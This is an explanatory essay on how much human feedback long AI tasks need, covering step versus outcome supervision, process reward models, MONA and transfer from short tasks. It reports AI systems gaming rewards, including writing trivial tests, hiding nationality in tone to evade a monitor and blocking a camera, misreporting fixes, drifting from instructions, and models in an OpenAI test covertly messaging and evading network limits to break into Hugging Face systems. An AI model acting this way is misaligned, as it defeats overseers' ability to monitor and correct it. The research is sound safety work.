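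Grading can be slow even with a checklist. Each PaperBench checklist took several weeks to write, and grading an attempt by hand still took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues turned to an AI judge. An AI judge may also need more time when there is more to check. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, allows its AI judge 90 seconds per criterion, with a minimum of 40 minutes.

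How much work it takes people to check a mathematical proof depends on how it is written. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the theorem stated is the one they intended. A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

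Tests don't replace code review, though. *Does Order Matter?* notes that review is especially useful for finding defects that don't affect how software works now but make it harder to develop later.

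## Does judging each step work better than judging the result?

A bad method can produce the right result, and checking only the result does not reveal this. In experiments on mathematics problems, labeling each step reduced reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers and produced better reward models. But people have to read every step to label it, while a program can check millions of final answers. Since 2025, developers have used such automatic checks to greatly improve models' reasoning. Human step labels are therefore most useful where no program can check the result, or where it matters how the agent reached it.

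### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. A program checked the answers, and people checked the steps.

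One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
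| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Judging only final answers during training led to about as many wrong answers as judging each step, but it left far more bad reasoning. One solution, to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, included the statement that there are two days in a day, yet its final answer was correct.

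Most of the difference came from the human solutions, which are demonstrations rather than judgments. They supplied hundreds of tokens per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer. The last two rows show the effect of judging steps most clearly. There, 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions reduced reasoning errors only from 4.4% to 3.5%. That difference is well within the noise, because the raters who checked the steps often disagreed. The 4.4% figure would be 0.6% if both raters had to mark an error and 8.3% if one was enough.

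The reward model trained on outcomes did nearly as well because it had, in effect, learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched only 77% of the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics. An agent that talks to customers, for example, might get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating the customers.

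### 800,000 step labels

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger experiment at OpenAI, with models based on GPT-4. The team used a set of harder problems called MATH and paid people to mark each step of the models' solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution. The team had collected nearly 1.1 million labels but left out those from quality control and unfinished work. If each label took 30 seconds, collecting all 1.1 million would have taken about four and a half working years.

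The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution was right for 78.2% of them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the step-trained reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

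That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the step labels mostly covered solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled version, using their large reward model instead of people to label the same solutions both ways. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. The results also suggested that a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels, which could explain why the DeepMind team found so little difference in final answers.

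In the controlled experiment, showing reviewers convincing wrong solutions by itself made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution. Labeling was less efficient in an early phase of the project, when reviewers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

Reviewers also stopped at the first mistake, which limited the extra time that step labels took. Without an answer to check against, a reviewer can confirm that a solution is right only by looking for mistakes and finding none, so recording where the first mistake is takes almost no extra time. For an 11-step solution, the label has 12 possible values (a first mistake at any of the steps, or none), so it can carry up to 3.6 bits of information, instead of the one bit in a right-or-wrong label. Step labels therefore provide more information for little extra work when the reviewer has to read everything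 anyway, but they add a lot of work when someone could check the result without reading the steps.

This argument assumes reviewers can recognize the first mistake when they reach it. That is reasonable for a short mathematical solution, but pairs of annotators in LongRCA Bench chose the same step only 40% of the time on agent runs averaging 156 steps. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4 to write better ones.

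### When a program can check the answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could improve substantially without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning model R1-Zero with a program that rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

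DeepSeek tried step rewards and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind research projects, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Scoring steps with a learned reward model also leads to reward hacking, in which the system being trained finds ways to score highly without doing what the developers want. The developers then have to keep retraining the reward model.

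The earlier experiments measured how much a model learns from each label. DeepSeek's results showed that this matters less when a program can label millions of attempts with almost no human effort.

However, DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking concerns learned reward models, and the company did not compare its method with human step labels at the same scale. Its method also depends on problems with checkable answers. For tasks such as writing, *DeepSeek-R1* used learned reward models to judge the response, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

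Checking only answers can also leave bad reasoning in place. In the DeepMind experiments, a model trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4% of its correct solutions, compared with 5.5% for the same kind of model trained on a reward model's scores. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. A test suite might come close to such a measure for the shop's discount code, but probably not for a payment system that other programmers have to maintain for years.

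### Step labels without people

Developers can also turn checkable answers into step labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the difficulty of hiring enough experts as a reason to automate the work. The usual method stops a solution after a given step and has a model finish it several times from there. A program then checks how many of these continuations reach the right answer. As *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) defines it, the "soft" label for the step is

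M / N

where N is the number of continuations, often eight, and M is the number that succeed. A "hard" label instead marks the step right if at least one continuation succeeds. Suppose six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 of a solution, but only one of eight after step 4. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.125, which suggests that step 4 was a mistake. The hard labels mark both steps right.

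These labels measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is right. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a model may repair a mistake while finishing the solution. If each of eight continuations has a 10% chance of repairing the mistake, at least one will succeed 57% of the time, and the wrong step will get a hard label of "right". On hard problems, a right step can be labeled "wrong". If the model has only a 10% chance of success even after a right step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise in such labels to the limits of the model that writes the continuations.

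In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested how well each model found the first mistake in a solution, or recognized that there was none. The scores combine accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes, and a perfect score is 100.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Average score | School problems | Hardest problems |
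|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Continuations worked best on school problems, where the model usually finishes correctly after a sound step, and worst on the hardest problems. On the hardest problems, the reward model trained on continuations recognized only 54% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on human labels recognized 86%. Zhang and colleagues improved the automatic labels by keeping only the examples where the continuations and the language model agreed on where the mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting reward model found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

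The ranking changed when the reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. They all scored between 64.9% and 65.9%, with human labels last, while a simple majority vote scored 66.2%. This test does not penalize a reward model for accepting bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Many step reward models also gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests they had partly gone back to judging results. Developers who test reward models only on final answers could therefore overlook the benefit of human step labels.

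Automatic labelling also takes much more work as tasks get longer. Every continuation has to run to the end of the task, so the number of extra steps grows with the square of the length. With eight continuations after each step, a 10-step solution takes 360 extra steps and a 100-step solution takes 39,600. The 2,000-step payment system would take about 16 million, and someone would have to judge 16,000 finished payment systems to label a single attempt. The method saves human time only if a program can judge the results. Giving every step the label of the final result takes less work, but *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* describes the resulting estimates as less accurate.

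### Rewarding progress

Labels from continuations can mislead training even when they are perfectly accurate. *StepWiser* (2025) explains that these labels estimate a step's Q-value, the expected final result if the agent takes that step and then follows a reference policy. Jia and colleagues proved that an agent trained to maximize its total Q-value may learn the wrong policy. Training on a step's advantage instead, which is its Q-value minus the result expected before the step, avoids this problem.

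The proof uses a two-step task, which can be retold as a shop's agent choosing a payment provider and then setting it up, either carefully or with the default settings. The new provider is worth 1 to the shop with a careful setup and 0 with the default settings. The old provider is worth 2/3 with a careful setup and 1/2 with the default settings. The reference policy chooses the new provider and always uses the default settings, so it earns 0.

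| | New provider, careful setup | Old provider, careful setup |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum of Q-values | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of advantages | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses the old provider and loses 1/3, because the sum counts the old provider's default value of 1/2 twice, once when the agent chooses the provider and again when it sets up the provider. The advantage of the careful setup includes only the 1/6 that it adds. Over a whole attempt, the expected sum of advantages equals the attempt's expected value minus what the reference policy would earn. Since the amount subtracted is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages also has the highest expected value.

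In a written solution, subtracting the label before a step from the label after it estimates the step's advantage. In the earlier example, the soft label fell from 0.75 to 0.125, so the advantage of step 4 is −0.625. A drop this large is easy to detect, but most steps in a long task change the chance of success very little. With eight continuations on each side of a step and a success rate near 50%, the estimated change has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 5,000 on each side. Jia and colleagues' bound on the loss from inaccurate advantages also grows in proportion to the horizon.

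Rewarding progress also reduces what an agent can gain from a simple form of cheating. If a reward model gives 0.9 points to every sound step, an agent can get 18 points by adding 20 trivial but correct statements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of ways to train agents, report that trivial patterns can get high step rewards. One remedy is to reward the change in score from one step to the next and limit the size of that change, so that a statement that leaves the score unchanged gets nothing. According to the survey, this method reduces repetition and makes training more stable.

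But an agent can still benefit from raising the predicted score without improving its work. Huang and colleagues note that current reward models often score intermediate steps too optimistically. They also say that step rewards help inconsistently, with better results in coding than in creative writing.

### Feedback only where it matters

Most steps in a failed attempt are harmless, so feedback on every step may waste effort and add noise. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that corrects only the steps that contributed to the failure. After a failed attempt, the model reads the complete record, selects up to three such steps and writes a correction for each. Training then makes the model more likely to act at those steps as it would have after reading the correction. The rest of the attempt has no direct effect on training.

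They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on BFCL v3, a benchmark in which an agent calls software functions over several conversation turns, and on AppWorld's simulated apps. The table gives the average success rate over four runs.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Final results only | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback on every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Feedback applied to the whole attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
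| Correction of the first step that mattered | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Correction of up to three steps that mattered | 41.9% | 18.5% |

On BFCL v3, feedback on every turn did worse than training on final results alone. The per-turn feedback relied on what happened immediately after each action, so it could miss mistakes whose effects appeared much later. Targeted correction also reduced the time per training step from 85 seconds to 37 and peak memory use from 126 to 85 gigabytes.

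These methods differ in several ways, but in a separate experiment Yeo and colleagues varied only where the feedback was placed. They gave the model the same feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the step it concerned. On BFCL v3, the success rate rose by 2.7 percentage points with feedback at the start and by 8.7 with feedback just before the step. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

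The method depends on finding the right steps. The model selected 765 steps from 631 failed attempts, and a stronger model judged 91% of them relevant to the failure. When the stronger model chose steps independently, its choices agreed with the first model's for 85% of visible failures, such as a function call that returned an error. For mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation, they agreed 57% of the time and were within one turn of each other 85% of the time. Using the stronger model to write the corrections raised success on BFCL v3 from 41.9% to 48.6%.

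No people gave feedback in these experiments, but the results suggest where human reviewers could save time. Annotators in LongRCA Bench typically took 30 to 40 minutes to find the decisive error in a failed run. If a correction takes two minutes to write, finding and correcting that error would take about 37 minutes. At that rate, commenting on all 156 steps of an average run would add more than five hours. A reviewer who corrects only one step still has to read the record, so review time still grows with the length of the run.

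### Approving steps before anyone knows the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), written for the research organization Ought, that step supervision may also make AI systems safer. They say that for some long tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get. People still trust some work before seeing its result. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan. Training an AI system by supervising its steps depends on splitting long tasks into short ones that people can judge.

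Their second argument is that measures of results can be gamed. Such a measure records whether things seem good, and it may be easier for a sufficiently capable system to corrupt the measure than to do the work. For example, an agent rewarded for customers' overall satisfaction could gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people judge each action separately, the later change in preferences does not add to the action's reward, so training does not encourage this steering.

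Step labels alone do not guarantee this separation. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of all later steps, so it can reinforce an early step for making later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this incentive. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods train the action at step t to maximize different quantities:

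ordinary training: reward at t + expected rewards at all later steps

MONA: reward at t + approval at t

To give approval, an overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer considers each step worthwhile when the agent takes it. If a plan succeeds in a way the overseer didn't foresee, the agent gets no extra approval for the early steps.

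Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods, using the same step rewards for both. In one task, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very simple tests that poor programs could pass. The MONA model earned a lower reward during training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

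In another task, a model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from its own summary. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but encoded nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy did not, and was about as high as possible without using nationality.

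The cheating returned when approval depended on results. The researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval, instead of asking an overseer. The summaries again carried hidden signals about nationality, and the fixed copy responded to them. Automatic step labels also come from letting a model finish the task, so they can bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

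### What advance approval costs

The overseer has to foresee the value of a step, which limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA could still produce better-than-human performance, because people can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised. But an agent trained this way will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained on all the consequences of its actions. Ought likewise concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always do better on any single measure.

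This finding is compatible with the OpenAI experiment, where step labels improved final answers. Lightman and colleagues called that result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The findings differ because reviewers in that experiment could follow the mathematics. The limit matters when the best strategy is one that reviewers would not recognize as good.

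MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that returned the expected output for each test. It could also learn to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so longer tasks require more judgments. Approving all 2,000 actions of the payment system at two minutes each would take one person 67 hours per attempt. If an overseer could reliably judge blocks of 50 actions in 20 minutes each, the approvals would take 13 hours. Developers could train a reward model to give most of the approvals, but the agent might then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

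A reader of the Ought post suggested that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the desired outcome better instead of judging each step. This suggestion is most persuasive for work like the discount code, where a few more tests could cover nearly everything the shop cares about, and less persuasive for decisions whose results will take years to appear.

The evidence for MONA is still limited. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could usually detect and correct. They studied longer tasks only in a simple grid world, where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task after the first box, unless the agent blocks its view with one box and then pushes both in. Agents that considered only the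 next reward and the approval never learned this trick, but agents that planned far enough ahead did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, agents that planned a suitable distance ahead did good work without cheating, but the developer would have to know that distance.

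## Can feedback on short tasks stand in for feedback on long ones?

The growth rates in the theorems apply to a learner that starts from scratch at each task length. But an agent that has learned to process ten-step refunds has also learned something about hundred-step ones. If most of what it learned from short tasks, which are quick to judge, carries over to long ones, people need to judge only enough long attempts to correct the rest. If little carries over, the growth rates apply in full.

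Suppose a developer has $2 million for judging long tasks and needs only 1,000 judgments. Each can cost $2,000, which pays an experienced engineer for ten hours at $200 an hour. One engineer would need five working years to do them all, but 100 engineers could finish in two and a half weeks. The developer could first train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of cheap labels, then use the 1,000 careful judgments to correct the errors it learned from them.

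Ten hours is enough to judge a lot of professional work. An expert working at the GDPval graders' pace could grade a task that takes a person about 37 hours, but a PaperBench attempt took tens of hours to grade. Specialists may also charge more than $200 an hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million, or more than $300 an hour. At that rate, $2,000 buys less than seven hours.

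The weaker assumption is that 1,000 judgments are enough, which depends on how much carries over.

### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of different lengths, using the same amount of computation each time. A program checked only the final answer.

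| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 6 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Chains of one to five, shortest first | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Training on single problems made the model better at single problems and barely changed its results on long chains. If its errors were independent, a model that solves 86.8% of single problems would complete 49% of five-problem chains, not 3.9%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by splitting reliability into two parts:

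sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is right up to problem j, p is the chance of solving a problem on its own, and σⱼ is the reliability of tracking earlier results at depth j. Practice on single problems raises p but has little effect on σⱼ. Chaining may also make the problems harder, for example by producing awkward numbers.

Lengthening the chains gradually worked because some skill carried over to the next length. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the model enough successes to learn from in the next stage. Much less skill carried over to chains several problems longer than any in training. The model trained on chains of up to five problems completed only 2.2% of eight-problem chains.

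Accuracy also rose on some other kinds of problem, from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles, but fell slightly on geometry.

In a simplified model, Motwani and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if training uses only full-length tasks. It grows only polynomially if the tasks are lengthened gradually, as it does with step labels. But gradual lengthening still requires judgments at every length, including the longest. In another experiment, they replaced some of the long chains with short ones and got equally good results, but needed more training. That trade is attractive when a program checks the answers. With human judges, more training could mean more attempts to judge, which would offset some of the effort saved by using shorter chains.

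*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for sequences of insertions into data structures. Training on single operations gave only marginal gains on sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared short and long training examples in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, keeping the number of labeled steps equal. Their agent sorts and filters tables, choosing between two possible actions at each step. They trained a small model on 800 correct actions, taken either from 200 four-step workflows or from 50 sixteen-step ones. The model trained on four-step workflows completed all 20 test tasks of that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. The model trained on sixteen-step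 workflows completed 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

The short-trained model failed because longer workflows leave more tables in view. On sixteen-step tasks, its choices after the fourth step were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the same model completed 18 of 20 tasks. Hiding the other tables also gives the model a hint about which action is right, so the improvement can't all be due to having fewer tables in view.

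Training on simplified tasks did not reliably improve performance on the full versions. In all three repetitions, models trained on sixteen-step workflows with the irrelevant tables hidden completed 50 of 50 tasks when those tables were hidden and none of 50 when everything was visible. In a simulated science environment, however, training on the shorter view improved the model's choices in both views. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that the number of steps, the amount of text a model can read at once and its memory between steps can vary independently. Practice with long documents may therefore do little to improve performance on long tasks.

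A more hopeful result applies to agents that have to reach a given state, such as a position in a maze. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some policies that do well on nearby goals also do well on distant ones. The best route to a distant goal passes through nearer points, so an agent needs no new skill if it acts the same way when aiming for the distant goal as when aiming for the next point on the route. This result fits a robot crossing a building better than an agent writing a payment system, because nobody has mapped the points between the start and end of that task.

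### How much of a long task to supervise

Developers can also train on the beginnings of long tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) studied this for command-line agents that learn by imitating a stronger model. Supervising only the first part of each trajectory leaves the agent's later behavior undetermined, which adds bias, but supervising more of it exposes the agent to more varied situations, which are harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

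Suppose the student trains on the first h decisions of N trajectories. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts the teacher's actions over the whole task. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

B(h) + √2 Γ M √((C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / N)

The bias B(h) is the gap between the best full-task result and the worst one among policies that are optimal on the first h decisions. C(h) is the logarithm of the number of policies that differ somewhere in those decisions. M is the largest possible loss, and Γ limits how much an error in the early part can grow over the whole task. B(h) is zero when h covers the whole task, and Dang and colleagues assume that it never rises as h increases. C(h) can only stay the same or grow as h increases.

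An intermediate length can give the best guarantee, as in an invented example where a task has 100 decisions and the second term grows with the square root of h.

| Decisions supervised | Bias | Second term, 1,000 trajectories | Total | Second term, 4,000 trajectories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

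The total is lowest when half the task is supervised with 1,000 trajectories, and when the whole task is supervised with 4,000. A developer with few long examples may therefore do better to train on shorter stretches.

Dang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 59,000 trajectories, cut off after different numbers of tokens. The model then made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

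| Cutoff | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 tokens | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 tokens | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 tokens | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The total is flat between the last two rows, but results on individual tasks changed a lot. Eleven tasks improved and thirteen got worse. The longest cutoff helped most on tasks where the agent has to recover from a failure, but it also produced agents that kept working on a finished solution until they broke it.

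Training first at 8,000 tokens and then at 16,000 produced 123 successes, compared with 110 when training at 16,000 from the start. Keeping only the 75% of long examples that were most predictable to the partly trained model raised this to 126, while keeping a random 75% gave 122. Most of the improvement therefore came from the order of training, as with the mathematics chains, and less from the selection named in the paper's title.

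Dang and colleagues note that their bound measures how well the student imitates the teacher in situations the teacher reached, not whether the student completes tasks in situations it creates itself. An intermediate length can minimize the bound without minimizing the true error. The proof also assumes a finite set of policies and a student that fits its data perfectly, which real training only approximates.

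The theorem's most important assumption for human oversight is that Γ is moderate, meaning that good early behavior limits later errors. But Γ can be arbitrarily large, because a policy that is nearly perfect early on may behave very differently later. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a developer would want to know. The experiments also used no human labels, and an imitated trajectory carries far more information than a verdict.

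### Would 1,000 long judgments be enough?

1,000 verdicts are far too few for an agent that starts from nothing. In the two-action problem, the learner needs about H²/Δ² trajectories, so if Δ is 0.1, 1,000 verdicts are enough for only about three steps. If reviewers are right only 60% of the time, 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 40 perfect ones.

Correcting a reward model that already works on short tasks can take much less feedback. Carefully judging 1,000 long attempts that it approved gives an estimate of how often its approvals are wrong, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the reward model makes different mistakes on 30 kinds of task, each kind gets only about 33 judgments, and the margin for each grows to 17 points. So 1,000 judgments are enough if the reward model makes only a few regular errors on long tasks that it doesn't make on short ones.

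The training experiments used widely different numbers of examples. Nie and colleagues needed only 50 long workflows, but each was labeled with the correct action at all sixteen steps. In the command-line experiments, further training on about 9,800 randomly chosen long examples raised successes from 97 to 111, and training on about 29,400 raised them to 122. Motwani and colleagues used 1,000 problems, 200 at each length, but the model attempted them repeatedly over 1,000 training steps, and a program judged the attempts.

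None of these experiments used people's judgments of day-long work. Together they suggest that 1,000 verdicts could be enough to adjust an agent that is already competent at long tasks, especially if reviewers also use their ten hours to write corrections. They give little reason to expect that 1,000 verdicts would teach an agent to keep track of a long task if it couldn't already.

### Work without clear or fast feedback

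Much long work also differs from short tasks in kind, because nobody can quickly tell whether it is good. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included some tasks of this sort. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving at coding, where programs can check the results.

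This suggests that skill learned from fast, clear feedback carries over only partly to research judgment. The result is not a clean test of task length, though, because scoring an argument need not take long. The same gap appears in ordinary programming. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. Training an agent to pass more such tests would not necessarily teach it what maintainers want.

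How easily people can check a task is still a poor guide to how well agents will do on it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various factors, compared the grades with how hard the tasks were for AI, and concluded that simple, measurable properties don't describe agents' strengths well. Developers therefore can't rely on a checklist of such properties to predict which long tasks need human judgments of their own.

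### Does good conduct carry over?

An agent also has to behave acceptably in situations that its training did not include. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits, while teaching it ethical reasons generalized better. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) that adding such reasons cut misbehavior from 22% to 3%, while the usual method cut it only to 15%.

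The same article describes Anthropic's Model Spec Midtraining, which reduced misaligned behavior in unfamiliar agent settings from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another. It also reduced the data needed for later alignment training by a factor of roughly 10 to 60. If a reduction of that size held for day-long tasks, it would offset much of the 100-fold increase in labels calculated earlier for going from 10 steps to 100.

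In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks. The results are encouraging for problems that developers can show in a short exchange, but they are weaker evidence about problems that arise only after hundreds of actions.

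### Failures that short tasks don't contain

Some failures can happen only after a model has built up a long record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) identifies one called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. The effect appeared in simulated household tasks and online shopping as well as in artificial tests. A reviewer who judges only fresh, short attempts will rarely see it.

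Short tasks can also fail to reveal drift from instructions. Suppose the owner of the online shop tells its agent at the start never to change past orders. The agent may obey for 50 actions and then, 1,000 actions later, edit old orders to make the accounts balance. Labels on 50-action tasks would show only that the agent obeyed.

Concealed shortcuts often appear only after something has gone wrong. In one of the command-line tasks, the agent had to collect data from a website. The model trained on the shortest stretches never recovered after seeing the bug in its data. In some attempts it dismissed the bug as acceptable, and in others it edited the final report but left the data file corrupted. Someone who judged only the opening of those attempts would have found nothing wrong.

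A series of actions can also be dangerous when few of them look dangerous alone. 虎嗅网 describes an internal OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which researchers isolated several models from one another. The models used an internal software-package service to exchange messages, shared ways around the network restrictions, and broke into some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer who saw only a single write to the package service might well have approved it.

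Developers can bring some of these situations into short tasks by saving the state of a long run and asking the agent to continue from there. But the choice of starting point affects the result. Nie and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model, without special training, from correct midpoints of sixteen-step workflows. After the fourth step, it chose the expected action 82% of the time. If one wrong choice had ended the task, it would have completed about 9% of the workflows, even if it had got the first four steps right. In full runs it completed 16 of 20, because the software rejected wrong actions and let the model try again. Where nothing rejects a wrong action, short tests could instead overestimate success on full runs, since the agent's own mistakes would leave it in worse states than those the developers prepared.

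## Can splitting a task into parts keep the cost of checking it down?

Decomposition splits a real long task into short pieces for people to judge. Each judgment can then stay short however long the task is. The number of judgments still grows with the task, though it can stay small if something reliably leads the reviewer to the faulty part. Both ways of limiting the work depend on good parts making a good whole, which is often not the case in software.

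### A tree of judgments

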